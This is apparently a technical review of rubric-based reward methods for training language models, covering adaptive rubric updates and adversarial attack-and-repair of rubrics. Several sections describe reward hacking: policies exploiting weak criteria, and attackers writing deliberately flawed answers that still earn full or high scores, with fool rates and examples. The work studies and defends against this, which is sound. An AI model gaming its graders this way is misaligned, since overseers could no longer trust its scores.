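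When criteria qualify for replacement, GPT-5.4 compares the eight answers and replaces up to three of the criteria, keeping the maximum points for each. The grader, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores the same eight answers on the replacements, and the policy updates on the new total. Accepted replacements remain in the rubric for later visits to that prompt. The method requires only 7.8% more model requests than training on fixed rubrics.

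The main test is writing video scripts from a short request. In one example, all eight scripts contain every element the request asked for, so the coverage criterion has saturated. GPT-5.4 replaces it with a criterion that checks whether the ending explains the earlier clues. A script whose ending explains them keeps full marks. Another reveals that its ghost was a fear of failure but leaves the supernatural events unexplained, so it gets no marks. Unlike the headings in the patient example, this difference matters to the person the output is for.

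*RARE* compares three ways to word replacement criteria. A positive criterion rewards a quality, a negative one gives an answer full marks if it avoids a fault seen in other answers, and the mixed version uses both. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained separately for three types of video. The scores below are averages over four training runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Rubric used in training | Score |
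|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, one per prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed, shared by all prompts for a video type | 72.8 |
| *DR Tulu*'s method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| *RARE*, positive replacements | 74.0 |
| *RARE*, mixed replacements | 74.6 |
| *RARE*, negative replacements | 75.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.8 points is measured against fixed rubrics written for each prompt. Against the shared rubric, which did slightly better, the gain is 3.0. *DR Tulu*'s method scored below both, contrary to the results in its own paper. But the adapted version had no search results to use, and scripts have few facts to check, so the comparison is better evidence about ranking criteria by variation than about the complete method. Negative replacements may do best because they can describe a specific fault while leaving the policy free to fix it in different ways. They also stayed useful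 for longer. By the second pass through the data, 24.5% of the negative criteria that had exposed a difference were saturated again, compared with 34.1% of the positive ones.

On the answers that triggered them, 78.2% of negative updates restored some variation in score. This test favors the new criteria, because the old ones by definition gave those answers identical scores. A fairer test in the appendix scores newly written scripts on both sets of criteria. At the end of the first pass, the new criteria showed room for improvement in 53% of groups. The paper's figures imply that the old criteria, which *RARE* had discarded as saturated, would have done so in 44%. By the end of training, the figures were 43% and 34%. The new criteria were more informative, but many of the old ones hadn't permanently stopped working.

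In the same test, new scripts earned 94% of the points on the discarded criteria after the first pass and 96% at the end, so the policy seems to have kept what it learned earlier. A criterion for a rare but dangerous medical error might need a stricter guarantee than a high average.

### When the scoring method is at fault

Answers can also receive the same score because of how the grader assigns points. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRS* that a group of answers may have nearly identical scores because the criteria are too vague, or because a grader using a continuous scale puts every decent answer in the same narrow range. Rewriting the criteria helps with vagueness, but a compressed scale calls for a different scoring method. Their system can switch to a checklist or to deductions for particular faults, and can change how the separate scores are combined. In their example,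 an answer that contains invented statistics can still score well if a criterion for supporting evidence is averaged with the others, whereas a separate penalty can lower its score sharply.

Every five training steps, a language model examines recent answers and their scores, suggests a cause for any problem and proposes several revised reward systems. The program tests each revision on the same stored answers as the current system and adopts one only if it fixes the problem without disturbing scores that were already sensible. This check is stronger than testing for variation alone, because a criterion for headings would also have to fix a diagnosed fault. The check still depends on the model diagnosing the right fault. Methods such as SibylSense, EvoRubrics and RLAC go further by actively searching for weaknesses that current answers can reveal.

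### Measuring progress when the rubric changes

Updating a rubric makes scores from different stages of training incomparable. Suppose a warfarin answer earns the full 10 points, and the developer then replaces the saturated 5-point ibuprofen criterion with one for asking about swelling. The same answer, if it doesn't ask about swelling, now scores 0.5 instead of 1.0. Relaxing a criterion instead makes an unchanged policy seem to improve. *RARE* keeps the maximum number of points constant, so its rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but 0.8 in week one and 0.8 in week three still measure different things. When it introduced negative replacements, the average score on the affected criteria fell from 1.00 to 0.82, although the scripts were the same.

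*EvoRS* keeps the reward system fixed between updates, so scores are comparable within each stage but not across stages. A developer who wants to know whether the policy improved over a whole run needs a measure that the updates cannot affect, such as a fixed held-out rubric or outside judges, and all five studies used such a measure.

| Study | Measure kept separate from the changing rubric | Reported gain (points) |
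|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Held-out human-written criteria, a judge model, public benchmarks | 2.2 (general) and 2.3 (expert) over fixed rubrics |
| *DR Tulu* | External benchmarks with their own rubrics | Up to 2 over fixed rubrics |
| *RARE* | Twelve fixed metrics, two judge models, human readers | 3.8 over fixed rubrics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | 2.5 (Qwen3-4B) and 2.4 (Qwen3-8B) over fixed rubrics |
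| Li and colleagues | Writing and role-play benchmarks, three judge models | 2.1 (writing) and 4.8 (role-play) over the original policy |

The gains were measured on different scales and tests, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains. The evaluations also differ in how independent they are of training. In the OnlineRubrics experiments, GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training answers and the held-out ones, and the main comparison by Gunjal and colleagues has the same weakness. In *RARE*, GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the twelve fixed metrics. *RARE* partly makes up for this with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and with five doctoral students who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had written them. The students preferred the negative version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13. They were computer scientists, not screenwriters,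 but they had no part in writing the criteria.

*DR Tulu* reports that higher training rewards usually went with better benchmark results within a single run, but that across runs, the models with the highest training reward were not always the best on the benchmarks. Training reward is therefore less reliable for comparing runs, which is what a developer does when choosing between two ways of updating a rubric.

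*RARE* also tested a single update in isolation. For each video type, it trained two copies of a partly trained policy for 20 more steps, one with the old shared rubric and one with the revised version, keeping everything else identical, including the order of the prompts. On the fixed metrics, the copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. The improvement can therefore be attributed to the update, at least for these three policies, but 20 steps are too few to show whether repeated updates would eventually drift.

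## Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

Methods that revise criteria during training usually find a weakness only after it shows up in the policy's answers, and by then the policy may have learned to exploit it. In the simplest form of adversarial probing, a developer looks for weak criteria before training by asking a language model to write a poor answer that still satisfies the rubric. If the model can do this on request, a policy rewarded for satisfying the rubric may learn to write similar answers.

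### Probing with a single bad answer

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this probe to compare two kinds of rubric. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote one rubric of each kind for each of 400 prompts. GPT-4o then wrote an answer for each rubric. It was told to meet every criterion but to make the answer poor wherever the rubric had no criterion, for instance with subtly wrong facts or missing warnings. Finally, GPT-4o rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10 without the rubric. A higher rating suggests that the criteria cover more of what matters, because an answer has to be better to meet them all.

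The single-role rubrics came from a prompt asking one general evaluator for all the criteria. For the multi-role rubrics, the model wrote five short rubrics, one each as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. A program then combined them, deleting only criteria with identical wording. The answers written for the multi-role rubrics received higher ratings, so by this measure those rubrics left fewer gaps.

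In one example, the prompt asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ, a stock exchange with thousands of companies. The single-role rubric gives its highest weight to listing all of them. The multi-role rubric rewards an answer for admitting that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope. (The ImpossibleRubrics benchmark tests rubrics on impossible tasks more systematically.)

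The example also exposes a flaw in the probe. The printed answer that supposedly passes the single-role rubric covers only Apple and Amazon, so it doesn't list all the companies. Fu and colleagues don't describe any check that an answer meets the criteria before GPT-4o rates it. A poor answer that fails the rubric isn't evidence of a gap, because the rubric would have caught it.

Using GPT-4o as both attacker and judge can also miss errors that GPT-4o doesn't recognize. If it hasn't learned that a swollen knee matters in someone on warfarin, it won't deliberately omit the question about swelling, and it won't lower the rating when the question is missing. General leniency towards its own writing matters less, because GPT-4o wrote the answers for both kinds of rubric. But a longer rubric may push the errors into finer details, where the judge is more likely to miss them, making the rubric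 look more complete than it is.

The multi-role rubrics were longer. Each role wrote three to seven criteria, so the combined rubric could have up to 35, while the single-role prompt asked for no more than ten. Extra criteria would probably constrain an attacker even if the roles contributed nothing. Fu and colleagues controlled for length in a separate test of preference accuracy by running the single-role prompt five times and pooling the results. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the pooled rubrics chose the right answer 45.1% of the time, compared with 55.1% for multi-role rubrics and at most 44.8% for any one of the five roles. The roles therefore seem to add something beyond length, though the attack experiment did not include this control.

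### How RubricArmor attacks and repairs a rubric

The one-shot probe rates a rubric but doesn't improve it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the bad answers to repair the rubric. Its method, RubricArmor, runs before training and needs only the prompt. All criteria have equal weight, so the score s(x, y; R) of an answer y to a prompt x is the fraction of the criteria in rubric R that the answer meets.

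One of their examples is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Suppose that the rubric has a single criterion, that the answer names Paris as the capital. With invented wording for the answer and criteria, a round of RubricArmor would go as follows:

1. **Attack.** The attacker reads the prompt, the current criteria and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer, "The capital of France is Paris, a large city in Asia", and describes the defect, which is that Paris is not in Asia.
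2. **Full-score check.** The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, checks the answer against each criterion separately. The answer meets the only criterion and scores 1 out of 1. If it had missed a criterion, the attacker could have used the grader's feedback to revise it.
3. **Confirmation.** A quality judge reads the prompt, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the criteria or the score. It decides whether the defect is present and whether it does substantial harm to the answer.
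4. **Repair.** The repairer makes the smallest change that would catch this defect and similar ones. Here it adds the criterion "Any location given for Paris is in Europe."
5. **Re-grading.** The grader scores the same answer on the revised rubric. The answer now meets one criterion of two and scores 0.5.
6. **Review.** A reviewer compares the old and new criteria, along with the grader's verdicts and reasons. It checks that the answer now fails because of the confirmed defect, that the rubric's other valid requirements remain and that the change doesn't exclude correct answers.

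An attack counts as successful only if

s(x, y; R) = 1 and q = 1

where q = 1 means that the quality judge has confirmed a substantial defect. A revised rubric R′ replaces R only if

s(x, y; R′) < 1 and b = 1

where b = 1 means that the reviewer has approved the revision.

The Paris rubric was missing a criterion, while the rubric in the paper's other example has one that is too loose. It asks for a definition of convergence without stating what convergence means, so the grader accepts a wrong definition. The repair adds the correct definition to the criterion. This follows the repairer's instructions, which set the same three requirements for a usable criterion as *Chasing the Tail*.

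A memory stores past attacks, their outcomes and the accepted repairs. The attacker uses it to plan its next attempt, and the repairer uses it to avoid undoing earlier fixes. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision, and the last accepted rubric becomes the reward. Generating a rubric directly takes one request to a language model, while a round that ends in a repair takes about 13 for a rubric with four or five criteria, since the grader checks every criterion twice.

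### Preference accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured the rubrics' preference accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs from three benchmarks, with half credit for ties. One of the nine sets, Chat-Hard, tests whether a judge notices subtle departures from an instruction. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics for every method in this table, including two cut-down versions of RubricArmor.

| Method | Average of nine sets | Chat-Hard |
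|---|---|---|
| Direct generation from the prompt | 70.11% | 74.67% |
| Chasing the Tail | 73.97% | 72.37% |
| RubricArmor, defects described but no answer written | 71.69% | 69.08% |
| RubricArmor, answers written without deliberate defects | 72.80% | 70.83% |
| RubricArmor, complete | 77.09% | 78.73% |

The complete method outperformed direct generation on all nine sets and every competing method on seven. Chasing the Tail, which refines a rubric by comparing strong answers, had the best average among the competitors. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals (on JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so the gain comes mostly from better criteria.

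The largest gains over direct generation, 12 to 13 points, were on JudgeBench's reasoning, maths and knowledge questions. The gains were 4.1 points on ordinary chat and 1.7 on safety. Repairing a maths rubric can mean adding the correct result to a criterion, so that the grader only has to compare the answer with it. An essay or a reply to a worried patient has no such result, so the 7-point average gain may overstate the benefit for open-ended tasks.

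The gain also depends on which model writes and repairs the rubrics and which model grades with them. When Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, overall accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 11.5 points. With GPT-4.1 it rose by 3.2 points, and with GLM-5.1, whose direct rubrics already scored 85.4%, it rose by 0.9. Yang and colleagues then had five other models grade with the finished Gemini rubrics. Repair still helped with every grader, but on JudgeBench it added between 6.7 and 8.1 points instead of 11.5. Part of the original gain therefore seems specific to GPT-4.1-mini, the grader the attacks targeted.

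### Why the attacker has to write a bad answer

One version of RubricArmor only asks a model to describe what is wrong with its rubric, then fixes whatever it names. This takes less compute, but its average is only 1.6 points above direct generation, and on Chat-Hard it scored 5.6 points below the unrepaired rubric. Without an answer to examine, the grader can't check whether the rubric already catches the defect, and the quality judge can't check whether the defect would matter. The repairer may then add requirements that the task doesn't have. Yang and colleagues suspect that these unverified repairs penalised good answers.

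Giving the repairer a concrete answer is not enough either. In the other cut-down version, the attacker writes an answer that satisfies the rubric but isn't pushed to make it bad, and the repairer revises the rubric without the quality judge confirming that the answer is bad. If the answer is good, the rubric doesn't need repair, and a change that lowers the answer's score makes the rubric worse. This version gained 2.7 points on average but also fell below direct generation on Chat-Hard.

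The complete method gained 7.0 points, more than the two partial versions combined. A deliberately bad answer gives the repairer a specific failure to detect and lets the grader test whether the new criterion detects it. The partial versions don't separate the effect of the bad answer from that of the checks around it, because both also skip the quality judge. The paper doesn't include an experiment with deliberately bad answers and no confirmation, which would show how much the judge contributes.

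### Policies trained on the repaired rubrics

Yang and colleagues generated rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three small policies on them with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They compared each policy on five measures with policies trained on other methods' rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were win rates for the Qwen2.5-7B policy, where Chasing the Tail led by less than half a point. RubricArmor led on the versions of those win rates corrected for length or style.

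This table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Policy | Before training | Direct generation | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The advantage over direct generation shrinks from 6.2 points for the weakest policy to 0.7 for the strongest. The paper gives no error margins, so a lead of a few tenths of a point may be noise, yet counting wins across 15 comparisons weights it the same as a large lead. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single lead.

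### Five roles for one model

In RubricArmor, one model writes the original rubric and also acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. Only the grader is a different model. This is safer than the one-shot probe, where nothing else checked GPT-4o's rating, but it leaves the same blind spot. A model that doesn't connect a swollen knee with warfarin will leave that criterion out of the rubric, fail to attack the gap and approve the result.

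*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that apply to many prompts, unlike RubricArmor's rubrics for single prompts. It assigns the roles to models from different companies. Kimi-K2-Thinking writes answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, DeepSeek-V3 scores them from 0 to 10, and Mistral-Large-3 decides whether the high-scoring ones are real exploits. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that Mistral-Large-3 confirms as real exploits.

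Repairing the rubrics lowered this rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely reduced agreement between judges. Allowing agreement to fall further brought the rate down to 29.9%. Preference accuracy stayed at about 65% throughout. A rubric can therefore become harder to exploit without getting better at predicting which answers people prefer. The reverse may also be possible, so RubricArmor's higher preference accuracy doesn't establish that its rubrics resist attack. Yang and colleagues don't report how often a new attacker could still exploit the finished rubrics.

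Separate models still make mistakes. Roy and colleagues found that a majority of three human annotators agreed with Mistral on only 72.7% of the exploits it had confirmed. If RubricArmor's quality judge were equally unreliable, more than a quarter of the defects it confirmed would be false positives, and the reviewer would have to stop the resulting repairs.

### Repairs that penalise good answers

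In the Paris example, the repairer could have written "States that Paris is in Europe" instead of "Any location given for Paris is in Europe." Both criteria lower the bad answer's score from 1 to 0.5, so both pass the re-grading step. But a user who asks for the capital of France may be happy with the one-word answer "Paris", and the first wording would also lower that answer's score to 0.5. Only the reviewer can prevent this, because no step grades an answer known to be good.

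*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a step. Its system generates its own training tasks and rubrics. For each task, a model writes an answer that exploits the rubric and an honest one without seeing the rubric. The system keeps a proposed penalty only if the exploit triggers it and the honest answer doesn't, and keeps a proposed positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't.

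This rule would reject the criterion that requires a mention of Europe if the honest answer were just "Paris", but not if the answer happened to mention Europe, so checking against a single honest answer won't catch every bad repair. The honest answer may also contain mistakes, since it comes from the same model as the exploit.

### Attacks that miss full marks

RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, and a dangerous answer meets four while an ordinary honest answer meets three. The dangerous answer scores 0.8 and doesn't count as a successful attack. But GRPO compares answers within a group, so scoring 0.8 against the honest answer's 0.6 is enough for training to reinforce the dangerous one.

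The honest answer lets Dai and colleagues measure this advantage directly:

lead of the exploit = s(exploit) − s(honest answer)

A rubric passes the test only if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the exploit. Nearly 99% of the generated tasks and rubrics failed, partly because the test counts an exploit as a success even if it scores 0.19 below the honest answer. Repairs accepted before training reduced a new exploit's average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01, although the system could rewrite the task as well as the rubric. During training, the attacker found another exploit after the first repair in 247 of 293 cases.

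RubricArmor stops after three rounds without an accepted revision, and more than half of its prompts stopped early under this rule. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric can pass this test and still have weaknesses that a broader definition of success would expose. Three failed rounds may also mean that the attacker was too weak or that the reviewer kept rejecting the repairs.

Dai and colleagues also measured what the attacks contributed to training. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a policy trained on self-generated tasks scored 0.424. Adapting the tasks and rubrics as the policy changed raised the score to 0.506, and adding attack and repair raised it to 0.533, a smaller gain.

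### Whether reward hacking falls

Yang and colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. RubricArmor kept its lead after correcting for length and style, so padding alone doesn't explain the lead. The trained policies also scored 2.0 to 3.3 points higher than the original models on HealthBench Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training.

Both results show improvement outside the training rubric, but a policy can improve on an outside benchmark and still exploit its rubric, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained one with a weak grader. Yang and colleagues don't report the exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues use, or compare judgments made with and without the rubric. Either would test the claim about hacking more directly.

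RubricArmor also has far fewer chances to find an exploit than a policy does. It stops after at most seven rounds per prompt, while each policy wrote 24 answers to every prompt during training, eight in each of three passes. The policy could also apply a trick learned on one prompt to all the others.

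## Adversarial probing during training

RubricArmor finishes its attacks before training starts, so it can't respond to anything the policy learns to exploit later. Three other methods make the attack part of training. Their adversaries are a policy trained on the current rubric, the rubric generator, and a critic that looks for one error in each answer. An adversary searching for weaknesses will also find differences irrelevant to the task, so each method needs a way to tell real weaknesses from irrelevant differences.

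### A policy trained on the current rubric

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, improve rubrics without changing the parameters of the model that writes them. The team, from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as the rubric generator and gives it a memory of criteria that worked on earlier prompts. Building the memory takes only eight prompts with expert reference answers. Qwen3-8B, which later becomes the policy, writes four answers to each prompt. An inner loop then cycles through the prompts:

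1. **Propose.** The generator compares the answers and writes criteria. On the first pass it also sees the reference answer. On later passes it has only the four answers and the memory, because most training prompts have no reference answer.
2. **Score.** GPT-4o, the grader, applies each criterion to the reference answer and to the other four. A criterion earns a high reward if the reference meets it and the others don't.
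3. **Store.** A language model files the criterion under a category, such as formatting, along with its reward and the prompt that produced it.
4. **Retrieve.** A program takes the best criteria from every category, for instance the top half, and passes them to the generator for the next prompt.

Drawing from every category prevents many similar high-scoring criteria from crowding out the rest. The reward in the second step is:

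reward of a criterion = (reference answer's score) − (mean score of the policy's answers) − (instability)

The first two terms make up the discriminative gap. Instability is the standard deviation of the grader's scores when it repeats the same evaluation. This term can be left out if the grader gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

*DR Tulu* ranks criteria by standard deviation, and the gap avoids one weakness of that method. Of the four warfarin answers that earned full marks, two use headings, and one of the other two asks whether the knee is swollen. Suppose that the reference answer also asks about swelling and is a single paragraph, shorter than all four policy answers.

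| Criterion | Reference | Policy's answers | Standard deviation | Discriminative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses headings | Not met | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Asks about swelling | Met | 1 of 4 | 0.43 | +0.75 |
| Is a single paragraph | Met | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

The criterion about headings ranks first by standard deviation, but scoring by the gap rules it out because the reference answer has no headings. Scoring by the gap also rewards criteria for qualities that none of the policy's answers has, although GRPO can't teach those qualities yet. But it gives the highest reward to the criterion about writing a single paragraph, which hardly matters to the patient. Any reference answer has many incidental traits, and scoring by the gap rewards every one that the policy's answers lack.

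When the rewards stop improving on a small validation set, the outer loop begins. Xu and colleagues train the policy with GRPO on rubrics written from the current memory, then sample new answers from the trained policy and run the inner loop again. Because the new answers meet most of the old criteria, the old gaps shrink and the generator has to find other differences.

In one example, a 69-year-old man has had weakness on his right side and trouble speaking for five hours, and imaging suggests a blocked large artery in the brain. The reference answer recommends removing the clot mechanically and explains that a clot-dissolving drug is unsuitable because it generally works best within about four and a half hours. Before the refresh, no criterion in memory required this comparison. The earlier answers were easy to reject on general grounds, such as burying the recommendation. After the refresh,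 the policy's answer was detailed and plausible but explained less clearly than the reference answer why clot removal was the better choice. The generator then produced a criterion requiring the answer to contrast the recommended treatment with the alternatives and justify the choice. It received a reward of +0.583.

The memory from before the refresh also contained formatting criteria with rewards as high as +1.000. One was "Avoids markdown formatting and presents the answer in a single paragraph." These criteria describe how the reference answers look, and a correct recommendation in two paragraphs would fail this one. The single-paragraph criterion has a higher stored reward than the criterion for justifying the choice of treatment, but both can still be retrieved because the retrieval rule draws from each category.

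The adversary in SibylSense maximises the rubric score, so its answers may be worse than the reference, equally good, or better in some respects. SibylSense has no equivalent of RubricArmor's quality judge and assumes that the reference is always the better answer. The harder stroke answer discussed imaging criteria and contraindications that the reference left out, and some doctors might have preferred it.

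### The evidence for refreshing the answers

Xu and colleagues tested the method on RaR-Medicine, the medical dataset from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and on GovReport, a set of US government reports with human-written summaries. They trained Qwen3-8B on each kind of rubric and used OpenAI's o4-mini to compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained model.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate, RaR-Medicine | Win rate, GovReport |
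|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics from the dataset | 49.6% | None available |
| Written from a few examples, without memory | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| SibylSense without adversarial refresh | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| SibylSense with adversarial refresh | 60.6% | 52.9% |

In medicine, the refresh added 4.6 points, about as much as the memory had added over rubrics written from a few examples. On GovReport it added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from noise without error margins, which the paper doesn't give. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first answers on GovReport may already have been diverse enough. They also propose two other adversaries, a model prompted with the rubric to write difficult answers and a search that refines answers step by step, but they tested only the trained policy.

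The win rates can't show whether the memory learned incidental traits, because the judge uses the same standard as the discriminative gap. The judge, o4-mini, was instructed to treat the reference answer as the gold standard and not to reward detail missing from it. For GovReport, the instructions also penalised differences from the reference in tone, formatting and length. A policy that had learned only to copy the style of the references could therefore win more often. The judge's standard may also be why the original rubrics did so badly, since they mostly reward content and policies trained on such rubrics tend to write longer answers.

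Another of the paper's examples shows that a criterion can separate answers for the wrong reason. The GovReport memory began with a criterion against excessive detail on funding figures, which earned +0.167. It later contained a broader criterion against figures and examples that the source report doesn't state, which earned +0.500. The generator reused the broader criterion on a new report, where the criterion's preference accuracy in favour of the human summary was 75%. For the same report, the generator with the earlier memory had written a criterion against unnecessary trade statistics, which reached only 50%. But Xu and colleagues describe the figures in the model's summary as distracting and never claim that the model invented them. If the report contains them, the summary meets the broader criterion, and a careful grader would find no difference between the two summaries on this point.

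### A rubric generator trained at every step

SibylSense revises its criteria between training runs. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, instead train the rubric generator and the policy within every step. Both are the same open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, with different LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that training changes while the rest of the model stays fixed. For each HealthBench training prompt, the policy writes four answers and the generator writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores every answer on every rubric, which gives a table of 16 scores. An invented version with three answers and three rubrics looks like this:

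| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Answer C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 | |

An answer's reward is the average of its row. A rubric's reward is the sum of four parts, each with a weight of 0.25:

- **Discrimination** is the standard deviation of the rubric's column.
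- **Diversity** measures how much the criteria differ in meaning, using a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers.
- **Alignment** is DeepSeek's rating, from 0 to 10, of the generated rubric's similarity to the physicians' rubric for the same prompt.
- **Constructiveness** measures whether the rubric helps the policy improve. The policy revises each answer with the generated rubric in view, and the reward is the average gain on the physicians' rubric.

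GRPO then updates both adapters, comparing the answers with one another and the rubrics with one another.

The rubric generator is a milder adversary than an attacker that writes deliberately bad answers. It receives only the prompt when it writes a rubric, so it can't target a flaw in a particular answer. Over many training steps, it learns which kinds of criteria tend to separate the policy's answers. It gets no discrimination reward for a rubric that every answer fails, because the scores don't vary.

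The discrimination reward depends on how far apart a rubric's scores are, not on which answer scores higher. In the example, Rubric 2 ranks A above B and Rubric 3 ranks B above A. Rubric 2 earns the higher reward because its scores differ more. The generator gets information about which ranking is right only from alignment and constructiveness, which both use the physicians' rubric.

### What EvoRubrics improved

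Ding and colleagues first trained the models to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, then ran each reinforcement learning method from that starting point. This table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Scores on HealthBench Hard and RaR-Medicine are percentages of the available rubric points. The MT-Bench score is a rating out of 10 for the first reply in a general conversation, and the FollowBench score is the percentage of instructions followed in full.

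| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0 | 38.7 | 6.40 | 23.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Training with EvoRubrics led to a HealthBench Hard score 8.9 points higher than training on the physicians' rubrics did, and it avoided the losses that those rubrics caused on the other tests. With Qwen3-8B, the lead on HealthBench Hard was smaller (42.3 against 38.3), and the MT-Bench rating fell from 8.04 before training to 7.48.

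Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test. The OnlineRubrics result also looks like a failed run. The policy's score fell to about a third of its starting value, whereas Rezaei and colleagues found that the same method beat fixed rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, OnlineRubrics scored 37.7, close to the score for the physicians' rubrics.

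Removing parts of the generator's reward lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench Hard score from 36.6 to between 29.1 and 34.5. Ding and colleagues call discrimination the core signal, but in their medical tests, removing constructiveness or diversity lowered scores more. A version with a frozen generator still beat the physicians' rubrics, so training the generator accounts for only part of the improvement.

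Ding and colleagues suggest that rubrics written by the policy's own base model suit the policy better than human-written ones. A simpler explanation is that their policy's reward averages four rubrics, so an odd criterion in one has less influence. A run with four human-written rubrics per prompt, or with only one generated rubric, would help distinguish these explanations.

The averaging may matter because some generated criteria score answers in the wrong direction. In one example from the paper, a user asks which signs of severe throat swelling might require urgent drainage. The rubric deducts 7 points for listing specific medical signs such as stridor, a harsh sound caused by a narrowed airway, and another 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, though the user needs both. The generator's instructions require roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, and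 a small model may sometimes make a criterion negative to meet the quota. The alignment reward may not penalize the mistake, since a rubric about the right topics can look similar to the physicians' version even when it deducts points it should award.

Training the generator also made its rubrics slightly better at predicting human preferences on RubricBench. Accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.0% to 52.4% for Qwen3-8B. Random guessing would score 50%, and a three-point gain is only about 34 more correct pairs, so this is weak evidence that the generator became a good evaluator in general.

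A training step with EvoRubrics took 78% longer than one with fixed rubrics. The paper lists four prompts per step for EvoRubrics and eight for fixed rubrics, so each prompt would take about three and a half times as long.

### Training without the physicians' rubrics

The self-supervised version of EvoRubrics drops the alignment reward and changes the constructiveness reward. The policy still sees the generated rubric when it revises its answers, but the same rubric now measures the improvement.

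This makes the reward partly circular. Suppose a warfarin rubric gives points for ending with a recommendation to ask a pharmacist. Some answers already do this, so the criterion separates them from the rest. The policy can easily add the sentence when it revises, so the rubric also appears constructive. A criterion that requires difficult clinical reasoning may earn less, because a small policy can't improve its answer enough to meet it. The two rewards thus favour requirements that are easy to meet, the same kind that policies exploit in fixed rubrics.

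The generator's remaining guidance comes from its instructions, DeepSeek's verdicts, the diversity reward and a weak KL penalty that keeps both adapters close to the base model. The instructions provide more guidance than the term "self-supervised" suggests. They specify points from −10 to 10 and five categories, such as accuracy and context awareness, as HealthBench's own rubrics do. The generator therefore receives some of the benchmark's design even without the physicians' criteria.

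On HealthBench Hard, the policy scored 34.0, well above the 27.8 from training on the physicians' rubrics. On the other three tests, it scored below both the untrained model and the imitation-trained model it started from. One of those tests, RaR-Medicine, is also medical, so the loss isn't limited to unfamiliar subjects. Ding and colleagues conclude that the interaction between policy and generator can by itself provide a rich enough training signal. The experiment shows that this signal can raise the score on one benchmark, but the other tests give little reason to think the answers improved overall. Ding and colleagues also warn that training both roles from one model may amplify shared biases.

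### A critic that names one likely failure

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to read each answer and name one criterion that the answer probably fails, which avoids the need for a rubric that lists everything that matters. An outside validator, such as a Wikipedia search or a program that runs code, then checks the answer against that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

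Wu and colleagues derive this game from the goal of writing answers that meet every possible criterion. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct only if every value is 1, so the quantity to maximise is the product:

R(a, c₁) × R(a, c₂) × R(a, c₃) × …

Because every factor is 0 or 1, the product always equals the smallest factor. A single failure makes both of them 0. The goal therefore becomes:

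maximise, over policies, the average of [the minimum of R(a, c) over all criteria c]

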